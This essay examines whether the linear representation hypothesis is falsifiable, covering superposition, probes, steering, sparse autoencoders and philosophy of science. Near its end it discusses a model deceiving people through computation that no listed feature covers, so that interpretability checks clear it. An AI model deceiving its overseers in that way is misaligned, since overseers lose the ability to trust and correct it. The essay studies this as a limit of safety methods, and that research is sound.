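# Is the linear representation hypothesis falsifiable?

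## What is the linear representation hypothesis, and who relies on it?

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that artificial neural networks represent features as directions in the space of their internal activations. A feature is a property or variable that researchers think a network represents, such as the language of a text, the mood of a film review or the presence of a curve in an image. Several standard methods in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how, assume the hypothesis.

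A network processes an input layer by layer. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that input. If the list has *d* entries, the activation is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in *d*-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. In large language models, *d* is usually in the thousands. Training, rather than a designer, determines what these numbers encode, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

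Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the claim the form from which most later work starts. They wrote at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard. In their account each feature *i* has a fixed direction $W_i$, and on any given input it has a value $x_i$, which is zero if the feature is absent and larger the more strongly it is present. The activation *h* is the weighted sum

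$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + x_3W_3 + \dots$$

In this formula, a feature's strength is the length along its direction, and the vectors of features that occur together add up. The formula doesn't specify how the network computes the values $x_i$, which are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the input. Recognising sarcasm, for example, may take many layers, but only the last step, from the feature values to the activation, has to be linear.

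Elhage and colleagues also cautioned that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". They had no settled definition of a feature. Counting any function of the input seemed too permissive to them, and counting only properties that humans understand seemed too narrow, since a network that predicts how proteins fold might detect chemistry nobody has noticed yet. Their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they conceded was slightly circular.

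### A worked example

Take a layer so small that each activation has only two entries, and suppose the network represents two features of a text: whether it is in French, along the direction F = (0.6, 0.8), and how formal it is, along the direction G = (0.8, −0.6). Both arrows have length 1 and they stand at right angles. For a text that is French to strength 2 and formal to strength 1, the network writes

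2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0).

Neither entry has a meaning of its own. The first, 2.0, is the sum of 1.2 from French and 0.8 from formality. To read out a feature, we take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.0 for French and 2.0 × 0.8 − 1.0 × 0.6 = 1.0 for formality, which are exactly the original values.

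To make the text more formal, we add 3 × G = (2.4, −1.8), which moves the activation to (4.4, −0.8). The formality reading rises by exactly 3, to 4.4 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 4.0. The French reading stays at 4.4 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.0 because the two directions are at right angles.

Networks plausibly come to work like this because a layer mostly takes weighted sums of the previous layer's output, and a weighted sum is a dot product. A neuron whose incoming weights match G can therefore detect formality in a single step. Elhage and colleagues call such features linearly accessible. If the network instead stored formality as the activation's distance from the origin, no single weighted sum could recover it. They concluded that nonlinear codes are possible but generally inefficient, and offered this as an intuition about what training should favour.

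A sum of directions on its own also describes only an unordered set of features, so representing a relation between them needs some further mechanism. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a scene with a duck and a capybara. If a network represents the scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, the activation is the same whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara is perched on the duck.

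### Superposition

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that a network's feature vectors can all be orthogonal (at right angles to each other) only if there are no more features than dimensions, and that beyond that point some have to overlap. A language model appears to store information about far more people, places and topics than it has dimensions. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not orthogonal.

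Elhage and colleagues observed this in a small network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. The output passed through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. When every feature was active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

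In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, reading out an inactive neighbour gives about 0.31 instead of 0, an error known as interference. Reading out either of the two arrows further away gives about −0.81, which the ReLU sets to 0. The arrangement works because features that are rarely active rarely interfere with one another. It works much better in larger spaces than in a plane, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The linear formula still holds under superposition, but the directions are no longer at right angles, so the readout is no longer exact as it was in the worked example.

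### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a linear function that researchers train to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. They collect activations *h* for inputs whose answer they already know, fit a direction *w* and a threshold *b*, and check whether *w*·*h* + *b* has the correct sign on new inputs. The method assumes that a flat boundary separates the cases. A successful probe does not establish that the variable is one of the features the network adds together to form its activations. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, imagines a network with a separate neuron for every combination of colour and shape. A probe can read "red" from this network by adding up the red-triangle neuron, the red-square neuron and so on, although the network has no feature for red.

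Steering reverses the operation by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, in order to change what the model does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which Anthropic researchers amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. Steering assumes that a direction means much the same thing whatever else is active, and that later layers respond to it. The second assumption can fail even where a probe succeeds. Wattenberg and Viégas point to several reports in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best vector for changing it. They tentatively suggest that a network may hold copies of one concept along several directions, for instance one for the toxicity of the current word and one for that of the previous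 word. A probe can pick out a copy that has little influence on the output.

Probes and most steering vectors require someone to name the feature first, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features that nobody has named. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Of all these methods, SAEs rely on the hypothesis most, because they adopt its whole formula and also assume that only a few terms are active at once. An SAE can only return a sum of directions, however the model actually represents information. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an SAE with 13 million features, some of them for individual neighbourhoods of San Francisco. The model could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, for which the SAE had no features. Chris Olah, who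 leads that line of work, estimated from this that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found.

Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers support claims such as "this model will never deliberately deceive". The list would be of little use if some of what the model computes is not in the form of directions.

### From connectionism to 2022

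The connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled thought with networks of simple units, already used most of the ideas behind the hypothesis. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) described a scheme in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. They noted that orthogonal patterns prevent interference but also prevent useful generalization. When patterns overlap, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions can raise its estimate that gorillas like them too. Two years later, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky combined patterns by adding them. He pointed out that a simple operation recovers the parts if the patterns that mark their roles are linearly independent, and a simpler one does so if those patterns are orthogonal. He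 also noted that such a memory overloads gradually as more is stored in it.

Directions became well known through a result about word vectors, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents individual words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained a network on 320 million words of broadcast news and found that pairs of words in the same relationship differ by roughly the same vector. For example, the vector from "apple" to "apples" is close to the vector from "car" to "cars". Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point very close to "queen". On 8,000 grammatical analogies of the type "good is to better as rough is to what?", this arithmetic gave the right word almost 40% of the time, while guessing would be right only a small fraction of 1% of the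 time.

The evidence that vector arithmetic solves analogies is weaker than the example "king minus man plus woman equals queen" suggests. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested the method on later word vectors and found that it works only if one excludes the three words in the question as answers. Otherwise the nearest word was the starting word in 93% of cases, as if king minus man plus woman gave "king". Even with those words excluded, returning the starting word's nearest neighbour, without adding the offset (woman minus man in this example), solved 70% of the plurals. The offsets did carry information, since accuracy over all categories in the same set of vectors was 0.60 with the offset and 0.24 without it. But accuracy varied greatly with the relation and the test. Lee and colleagues cite one widely used set of word vectors that scored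 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

By 2022 there was a second line of evidence from image networks, where researchers had found single neurons that respond to curves or to dogs' heads. A neuron corresponds to a direction along a coordinate axis. Many other neurons were hard to interpret because they responded to mixtures of unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues (2022) combined the two lines of evidence, proposing that features are directions, that some of these directions coincide with neurons, and that superposition explains the mixtures. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized the claim in two ways and proved that one version connects to linear probing and the other to steering.

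### How far the hypothesis has spread

Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". They found three uses from before 2022, all with other meanings. The earliest, from 1976, was about whether people picture numbers along an imaginary line. They counted 2 papers in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025, and they attribute the rise to *Toy Models of Superposition*.

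The survey sorts selected papers by how they use the hypothesis, which shows more about what depends on it than a count of phrases does. Eleven papers report examples that support the hypothesis, and six report counterexamples. Thirty-eight, by far the largest group, take it as a methodological assumption that justifies using probes, steering vectors or SAEs.

The counterexamples all appeared after the 2022 paper. Researchers have described language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral, and a recurrent network that stores positions in a sequence as something like the layers of an onion. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) takes it as known that some interpretable features are geometrically more complicated than a single direction, but still recommends studying them with sparse coding, the technique behind SAEs. This evidence appears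 to contradict the strong version of the hypothesis, which says that all the features a network uses are directions. The weak version says only that some are. Even so, reliance on the hypothesis grew fastest during these same years.

Defenders of the hypothesis have answered apparent counterexamples in three ways. They have attributed failed readouts to interference from other features in superposition. They have also redefined the encoded variable. In a network trained on the board game Othello, for example, probes for black and white pieces did poorly, but probes for "mine" and "yours" did very well. Finally, they have allowed a single feature to occupy several dimensions, so that a circle of weekdays in a plane can count as one linear feature.

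## What makes a hypothesis falsifiable, and which versions of this one qualify as stated?

Whether those three replies are legitimate depends on when it is reasonable to keep a hypothesis after a failed test. Philosophers of science have worked on that question since the 1930s, and their answers depend largely on the hypothesis's logical form, which differs considerably between versions of the linear representation hypothesis.

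### Popper's criterion

Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as the criterion that separates science from non-science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he considered a theory scientific if some possible observation would contradict it. He contrasted relativity with psychoanalysis. Einstein's theory implied that massive bodies deflect light, which was improbable by the physics of the day, and Eddington's observations in 1919 could have contradicted it. Popper could think of no human behaviour that psychoanalysts couldn't explain. He concluded that supporting evidence is easy to find but counts only when it comes from a prediction that might have failed, and that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

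One black swan would refute the universal claim "All swans are white", though no number of white swans could prove it. No search could refute the existential claim "Unicorns exist", an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, because there is always somewhere left to look, but finding one unicorn would prove it. Popper therefore placed purely existential claims outside empirical science, though he granted that unscientific ideas can be enlightening.

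An existential claim can still become testable when combined with a theory. Popper's example was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Chemists could not test "Element 72 exists" on its own, and their searches failed until Niels Bohr derived several of the element's properties from his theory of the atom. An existential claim can also be tested if it limits the search. Anyone could refute "There is a unicorn in this stable" by looking in the stable and finding none.

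### Where to put the blame

A hypothesis rarely implies an observation by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces this point to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, writing in the early twentieth century, and to the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who extended it from physics to all knowledge. If *H* is the hypothesis, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are auxiliary hypotheses (the extra assumptions needed to derive a prediction) and *O* is the predicted observation, a test has the form

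$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \rightarrow O.$$

If *O* does not occur, we can infer that at least one of *H*, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ is false, but not which one.

Suppose researchers want to test whether a network trained on a board game represents "this square holds a black piece" as a direction at its fourth layer. They predict that a linear probe will read the colour correctly 95% of the time, but it is right only 70% of the time. To make the prediction, they had to assume that the network uses colour rather than a related variable, that the fourth layer is the right place to look, that they trained the probe on enough examples, and that interference from other features is small. Any of these assumptions, if false, could explain the low score.

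Blaming an auxiliary assumption is often right. When Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun. But Vulcan didn't exist, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein's general relativity explained it.

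Popper answered Duhem with a rule that scientists should accept a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable. In a 1970 essay, Imre Lakatos developed this into a theory of how science progresses through what he called research programmes. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail. For Newtonians, the laws of motion and gravitation belonged to the core and the number of planets belonged to the belt. Lakatos saw nothing wrong with adjusting the belt. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments yield new predictions, some of which succeed, and degenerating if they only accommodate facts already known. By this standard, positing Neptune was a clear success, and positing Vulcan was at least a fair attempt because astronomers could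 look for it and fail to find it. Positing a planet that no instrument could ever detect would have been an ad hoc rescue.

Two of the three defences of the linear representation hypothesis, blaming interference and saying that the researchers named the wrong variable, adjust the protective belt. Either can be progressive, for instance if someone who blames interference also predicts that the readout will improve on inputs where few other features are active. The third defence, letting a feature occupy several dimensions, changes the core and so produces a new hypothesis that needs its own tests.

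A known weakness of Lakatos's standard is that it sets no deadline. A degenerating programme may recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos also suggested that a programme's success depends largely on the talent and resources of the people who advance it. That is a reason for caution in applying his standard to the linear representation hypothesis, because far more researchers have built on linearity than have looked for alternatives.

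### The weak version

The distinction between a weak and a strong version comes from a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Writing *L*(*f*) for "the network represents feature *f* as a direction", the weak version has the form

$$\exists f \; L(f).$$

The claim that some features are represented linearly has the same form as "unicorns exist", so no experiment can refute it. Researchers have published several representations that are not linear, but as Lee and colleagues describe, a defender can reply to each one that it wasn't among the "some" features the claim covers.

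They add that the domain of the claim keeps shifting. Two studies of "gender" may be about different features, one about whether a vector turns "king" into "queen" and the other about bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". New models also replace old ones, each with its own activation space, whereas physicists keep studying the same universe. One could refute "some feature in this network is linear" by checking every feature in the network, but nobody has a complete list of features for a language model.

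Lee and colleagues conclude that the weak version is the hardest to handle and question whether it deserves to be called a hypothesis. This seems right about how people use it, but the literal claim, that some features are represented linearly, has the simpler problem of already being established. One good example verifies it, and their survey tabulates examples from sentiment in film reviews to the latitude of cities. Whether the next feature is linear remains open, and the weak version implies nothing about that. Citing it therefore doesn't justify fitting a steering vector for a new concept at a new layer of a new model.

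A theory of which features are linear would make the weak version falsifiable, as Bohr's theory did for the claim about element 72. Lee and colleagues single out one candidate, from Merullo and others (2025), who studied two language models. They found linear encodings of relations whose terms often occur together in the training data, such as a country and its capital, but not of rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. The claim that frequent relations are linear and rare ones are not is falsifiable, because a single frequent relation without a linear encoding would count against it.

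### The strong version

If *U*(*f*) means that the network uses *f*, the strong version has the form

$$\forall f \; (U(f) \rightarrow L(f)).$$

The claim covers every feature, so a single one that a network uses but does not represent as a direction would refute it. Whether any observation could show that such a feature exists depends on what "feature" and "uses" mean.

If researchers may choose the features after looking at the network, they can define feature 1 as "whatever makes neuron 1 active", feature 2 as "whatever makes neuron 2 active", and so on. Each feature then has a direction, its neuron's axis, and together the features account for the whole activation. The strong version is then true of every network, including one with random weights, so no experiment could falsify it.

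Suppose instead that any function of the input counts as a feature. Then arithmetic alone makes the strong version false, unless the word "uses" limits which features it covers. Take 10,000 texts and a layer with 4,000 dimensions. A feature assigns one number to each text, so the possible features form a space of 10,000 dimensions. Linear readouts of the layer, each with a constant added, form a subspace of at most 4,001 dimensions. Nearly all functions of these texts therefore have no exact linear readout, but the network uses almost none of them.

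The interesting version lies between these extremes, and it needs a definition of "feature" that does not mention directions. The working definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* fails this requirement because it ties features to dedicated neurons. Under this definition, a property that never gets its own neuron, however large the network, is not a feature and can't be a counterexample, so part of the strong version becomes true by definition.

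The claim that a network "uses" a feature needs its own evidence. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (whether a feature can be decoded from the activation) from its use (whether later computation depends on it). A probe tests only formation. To establish use, researchers have to intervene on the activation and see whether the output changes as expected for that feature. A counterexample to the strong version therefore needs both an intervention showing that the network relies on the feature and a demonstration that no direction represents it.

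Smith's strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single interpretable meaning. This makes the claim easier to refute in principle, since there are more ways for it to be false, but it also introduces another undefined term, "interpretable".

Some wordings of the hypothesis are looser. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of steering and related methods, describes it as the claim that networks encode high-level concepts as "linear or near-linear features", which researchers identify with "directions or subspace". Each "or" makes the claim harder to falsify, because a curve is nearly linear over a short enough stretch, and every activation lies in some subspace, even if that subspace is the whole space.

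A sharper universal claim is the linear subspace hypothesis, which *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) credits to a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and others. It holds that all the information a model's representation carries about a concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, lies in one linear subspace, so erasing that subspace should remove all of it. In the 2023 paper's experiments, erasure removed most of the information about verbal number and about some more complex sentiment concepts in restaurant reviews. Because some information remained, the result supports an approximate version of the hypothesis, and someone has to decide how much remaining information would refute that version.

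### Three senses of "linear"

So far *L*(*f*) has stood for "represents as a direction" without a definition, and researchers have meant at least three different things by that phrase. In his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and said he had set out to learn whether it was true but soon turned to what it means. The talk was based on a paper by Park and colleagues that separates the three senses.

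In the subspace sense, familiar from word vectors, pairs of words that differ only in one concept differ by parallel vectors. In the measurement sense, a linear probe applied to the model's activation gives the probability of a concept's value, for example the probability that the next word will be French rather than English. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector to the activation changes one concept without changing others. It isn't obvious that a model with one of these properties must have the others.

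Park and colleagues connect them by means of the last step of a language model. The model turns the text *x* into a context vector λ(*x*), and it has a fixed vector γ(*y*) for each possible next word *y*. The probability of *y* is proportional to exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*)), a rule known as softmax. When we compare two words, the constant of proportionality cancels:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

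The difference between the word vectors is therefore a linear probe for the choice between the two words. If all male–female pairs have parallel differences, one direction is a probe for all of them. This is the paper's first theorem, and it shows that the subspace sense implies the measurement sense.

A good probe can be a bad steering vector, even in a perfectly linear model. Suppose a model has two dimensions, the word-vector difference for sex is (1, 0), and the difference for language, from English to French, is (1, 1). Adding the sex probe (1, 0) to the context vector raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of the French "roi" over "king" by 1, because (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1. The right steering vector is (1, −1), which still raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 but leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged, because (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0.

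A causal inner product converts the probe for a concept, which reads it, into the steering vector, which changes it. An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and a causal one makes any two concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, as sex and language can. In the example, the matrix *M* with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) defines one. Multiplying the sex probe (1, 0) by *M* gives (1, −1), the steering vector found above. Multiplying the language probe (1, 1) by *M* gives (0, 1), which changes the language and leaves the sex alone. Park and colleagues prove that a concept's probe and steering vector coincide under a causal inner product if one exists and there are enough independently varying concepts to span the space.

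Requiring a causal inner product to exist is a strong condition. Under any inner product, a *d*-dimensional space can contain at most *d* nonzero vectors that are all orthogonal to one another. If a model has more than *d* concepts that can each vary independently of the others, as superposition would suggest, no exact causal inner product exists for all of them.

Ordinary angles cannot be used instead, because training does not fix them. If we stretch and shear all the word vectors with an invertible matrix and apply the compensating change to the context vectors, the model's output probabilities stay exactly the same. This change keeps parallel differences parallel but does not preserve right angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalizes the point and concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat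 as the same. More reassuringly, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. But two separately trained models never have exactly the same output distribution, so the theorem does not remove Lee and colleagues' worry about new models.

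### What the experiments put at risk

An experiment can't refute the theorems, but it can show that their condition, parallel differences, fails for a given concept. Park and colleagues tested this condition for 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. For each concept, they left out one word pair at a time, averaged the differences of the remaining pairs to get a direction, and checked whether the omitted pair lined up with that direction better than random word pairs did. It did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

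They also steered the model by adding the male-to-female vector. Without steering, the model ranked "king" first as the next word after "Long live the". As they added more of the vector, "queen" rose to first place and "king" dropped out of the top five.

They describe these results as consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, but the exception matters only if the hypothesis is about every concept. The 26 successes are far more than enough to support the weak version, which is only about some concepts. The claim that every concept has a shared direction fails on one concept in 27, unless the thing–part relation is not a single concept or the word pairs were badly chosen. Either could be true, but both defenses are adjustments to the protective belt.

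The test was also lenient, because it required only that the differences be closer to parallel than those between random pairs. Some tolerance is necessary, since the definition taken literally requires exactly parallel differences, which no trained network will satisfy. Lee and colleagues raise a similar objection to studies that treat linearity as a statistical hypothesis. These studies typically reject a null hypothesis, for instance that a linear readout of an image network does no better than chance. Rejecting it rules out one alternative but doesn't show whether the representation is linear or has only a trace of linear structure.

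The evidence on orthogonality is weaker still. Park and colleagues found that most pairs of freely varying concepts were nearly orthogonal under their estimated inner product. But Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, report that the same pattern appears "practically everywhere", including places where it should not. Predicting near-orthogonality carried little risk in Popper's sense, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Lee and colleagues add that rescaling the space by the spread of its vectors, a step of the kind used to estimate the inner product, can also produce near-orthogonality among random vectors.

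The framework also covers fewer features than the general hypothesis. It defines a concept by pairs of outputs, so it needs concepts with natural opposites, which excludes a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended it to features without opposites, such as whether a word refers to an animal. These concepts are ways in which people can describe a change in the output and, as Veitch remarked in the talk, need not have any special status for the model. Evidence about them therefore does not automatically bear on "all features that a network uses".

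### Why the theorems stop at the last layer

All of this depends on the softmax rule, which takes the dot product of the context vector with each word vector. Only the last layer's activation is used as the context vector. When Nguyen and Leng (2025) restate the framework in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, they explicitly define the context vector as the last layer's output for the last token (a word or piece of a word).

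At a middle layer with activation *h*, the remaining layers still have to turn *h* into the context vector. If we call their combined effect *F*, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are

$$F(h) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

Since *F* contains many nonlinear steps, the log-odds need not be linear in *h*. Suppose *h* is a single number and the later layers square it. Adding 1 to *h* then raises the log-odds when *h* starts at 0 and lowers them when it starts at −1, so no fixed amount works as a steering vector. A middle layer may still turn out to be linear, but softmax doesn't guarantee this, so it would be a discovery about the network. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate-layer activations.

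Most practitioners study the middle layers, where Lee and colleagues report that probes and steering vectors tend to work best. One study they cite, which covered refusal, sycophancy and several other behaviours, found the strongest effects at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. The nonlinear representations in their table come most often from the last layer. Theory and experiment thus support linearity in different parts of the network, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem. The theorems do not apply to the middle layers, so citing them does not justify probing there.

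Lee and colleagues offer a simpler link between the senses that holds at any layer. If *v* is a concept's direction and the concept's value is defined as *h*·*v*, then adding α*v* to the activation *h* raises the value by α times the squared length of *v*. This is correct, but it only shows that the researcher's own measurement will change. The later layers may respond to something else, and it takes an experiment to find out.

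### Linear representation and linear accessibility

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives definitions that apply to any layer. In it, *f*(ℓ) is the activation that a text ℓ produces, and a feature $z_i$ is a function that assigns a number to each text, such as how positive its sentiment is. This number depends only on the text, not on the model. The paper then splits the hypothesis in two.

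Linear representation is the weighted-sum formula of *Toy Models of Superposition*, applied to a list of features $z_1, \dots, z_m$ with fixed representation vectors $a_1, \dots, a_m$. For every text,

$$f(\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(\ell)\, a_i.$$

Linear accessibility concerns the reverse step, from the activation back to a feature. There is a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with the activation recovers the feature to within an error ε, for every text in a set *S*:

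$$|b_i \cdot f(\ell) - z_i(\ell)| < \varepsilon.$$

Linear representation and linear accessibility can each hold without the other, though researchers have often treated them as equivalent. In the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, the network stores five features in two numbers as an exact sum of directions, so linear representation holds. Linear accessibility fails if ε is small, because no linear function can recover five independent values from two numbers. The opposite would happen in a layer that stored one feature *z* as the pair (*z*, *z*²). A probe that reads the first entry would recover *z* exactly, but the activation would not be *z* times a fixed direction, since strengths 1 and 2 give (1, 1) and (2, 4), which are not multiples of one vector.

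Steering relies on the hypothesis's claim of linear representation, probing on its claim of linear accessibility, and sparse autoencoders in their usual form on both. A failed probe therefore counts against linear accessibility but not against linear representation. Garg and colleagues prove that, when several features are active at once, a layer needs considerably more dimensions if linear probes must be able to read them than if any decoding method is allowed.

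Their definitions also give reason to doubt a common interpretation of the hypothesis, that unrelated features have orthogonal directions. Accurate probing requires each feature's probe vector to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors themselves may be highly correlated with one another.

Linear representation is falsifiable if the list of features is fixed. It then implies that two texts with the same feature values have the same activation. It also implies that features add. Suppose four texts are identical except that one has neither of two features, one has only the first, one has only the second, and one has both. Their activations must form a parallelogram, and a single set that does not is a counterexample. But the claim is no longer falsifiable if we can keep adding features to the list. In the example of (*z*, *z*²), we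 can declare *z*² a second feature and the formula holds again. If there are at least as many features as texts, and no text's feature values are a weighted sum of the others', then whatever the activations are, we can choose vectors that fit them.

Linear accessibility is the easiest of all these claims to refute. It is the claim that a suitable probe vector exists. There are infinitely many vectors to try, but one can prove that none of them works for a finite set of texts, provided that someone has fixed the feature, the texts and the tolerance beforehand. For example, if the activation for one text lies exactly halfway between the activations for two others, every linear readout of the middle text is the average of the other two readouts. If the feature has value 1 in the middle text and 0 in the outer ones, every probe is off by at least 0.5 on at least one of the three texts. A computer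 can make the same kind of check for thousands of texts at once, because the conditions on the probe are linear inequalities.

### The versions compared

| Version | Logical form | Refutable as stated? | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak version | Existential: some feature has a direction | No; one example proves it | Which features, how many, in which networks |
| Strong version | Universal: every feature that a network uses has a direction | Only after "feature" and "uses" have independent definitions | What counts as a feature, and what shows that a network uses it |
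| Strong feature hypothesis | The strong version, plus one interpretable meaning for each direction | Only after the same definitions, plus one of "interpretable" | Also what counts as a single meaning |
| Linear subspace hypothesis | Universal, for one concept: all information about it lies in one subspace | Yes, if the subspace must be smaller than the whole space | The size of the subspace, and how much leftover information is too much |
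| Shared subspace | Universal, for one concept: all its word pairs differ by parallel vectors | Yes; the thing–part relation failed in LLaMA-2 | How nearly parallel the differences must be, and which pairs count |
| Measurement | For one concept, a single linear probe predicts its value in every context | Yes; in the last layer it follows from the shared subspace | The required accuracy, and the layer |
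| Intervention | For one concept, adding a single vector changes it and no freely varying concept | Yes | Which other concepts to check, and how large a push to allow |
| Linear representation | For a list of features, every activation is their weighted sum | Yes with a fixed list; no if the list may grow | Which features belong on the list |
| Linear accessibility | For one feature, a single probe is accurate to within ε on every text in *S* | Yes, conclusively for a finite *S* | Nothing, once the feature, ε and *S* are given |

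## Does a network's whole computation decompose into linear features?

Of all the versions in the table, the strong feature hypothesis promises the most. If it is true, researchers could in principle list everything a network represents, and the list would explain the network. Lewis Smith's 2024 essay is an extended argument against it. The view he attacks has three steps:

1. A network represents every variable it computes with as a direction in activation space. This is the strong version.
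2. Each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand without studying the rest of the network. This assumption is known as monosemanticity.
3. Therefore a large enough catalogue of directions and their meanings describes the network's whole computation.

The first two steps are independent. A network could store every variable as a direction even if people could not understand many of those variables. It could also compute only with variables that people understand but store some of them in a nonlinear code. Smith complained that interpretability papers openly assume linearity and superposition but rely on monosemanticity without saying so, for example when they rate an SAE by how many of its features a reader can label from the texts that activate them. He doubted that many researchers would defend all three steps, but he thought their plans depended on all three.

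The most ambitious of these plans is the safety plan from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which relies on a complete list of features. Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* that machine learning usually measures average performance on a sample, and that nobody can test every input. With a complete list, researchers could instead check each feature, and everything the model did would be built from features they had checked. Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative.

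The plan needs the third step. If a model could deceive people through a process that involved none of the listed features, or if a feature labelled harmless did something else in unusual contexts, the check would clear a dangerous model. Looking for examples of worrying features is much less demanding because, as Smith points out, it requires only that some important things have directions.

### Is there a natural list of concepts?

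Smith's first objection to monosemanticity is that nobody knows what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" can be treated as one concept or as a collection of breeds, so it isn't obvious whether a network should have one feature for dogs, a separate one for greyhounds, or both. This shows that monosemanticity lacks a definition, but directions could still have meanings. A defender could base the definition on how the network processes its inputs, and say that it has a single dog feature if its later layers treat all dogs alike.

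Smith's example of coloured shapes is harder to answer. Suppose a network represents a coloured shape by adding a vector for its colour (red, green or blue) to a vector for its shape (circle, square or triangle). Six directions then account for all nine combinations. But an SAE with room for nine directions could learn one for each combination, such as "red circle". Both sets of directions reproduce every activation exactly. SAEs are trained to keep few directions active, so training favours the set of nine, which needs only one active direction per input instead of two. Smith compares this set to the number system of Funes, a character in a Borges story who gives every number its own name and can't see why that defeats the purpose of a number system.

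Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations, rather than the sparsest. In the simplest case, a feature that is either present or absent, and is present with probability *p*, costs

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input. They considered an SAE that has directions for two features, A and B, and asked when it should also have one for "A and B together". The extra direction always makes the code sparser, but it makes the description shorter only if A and B are strongly correlated. Minimising description length therefore avoids some pointless combinations.

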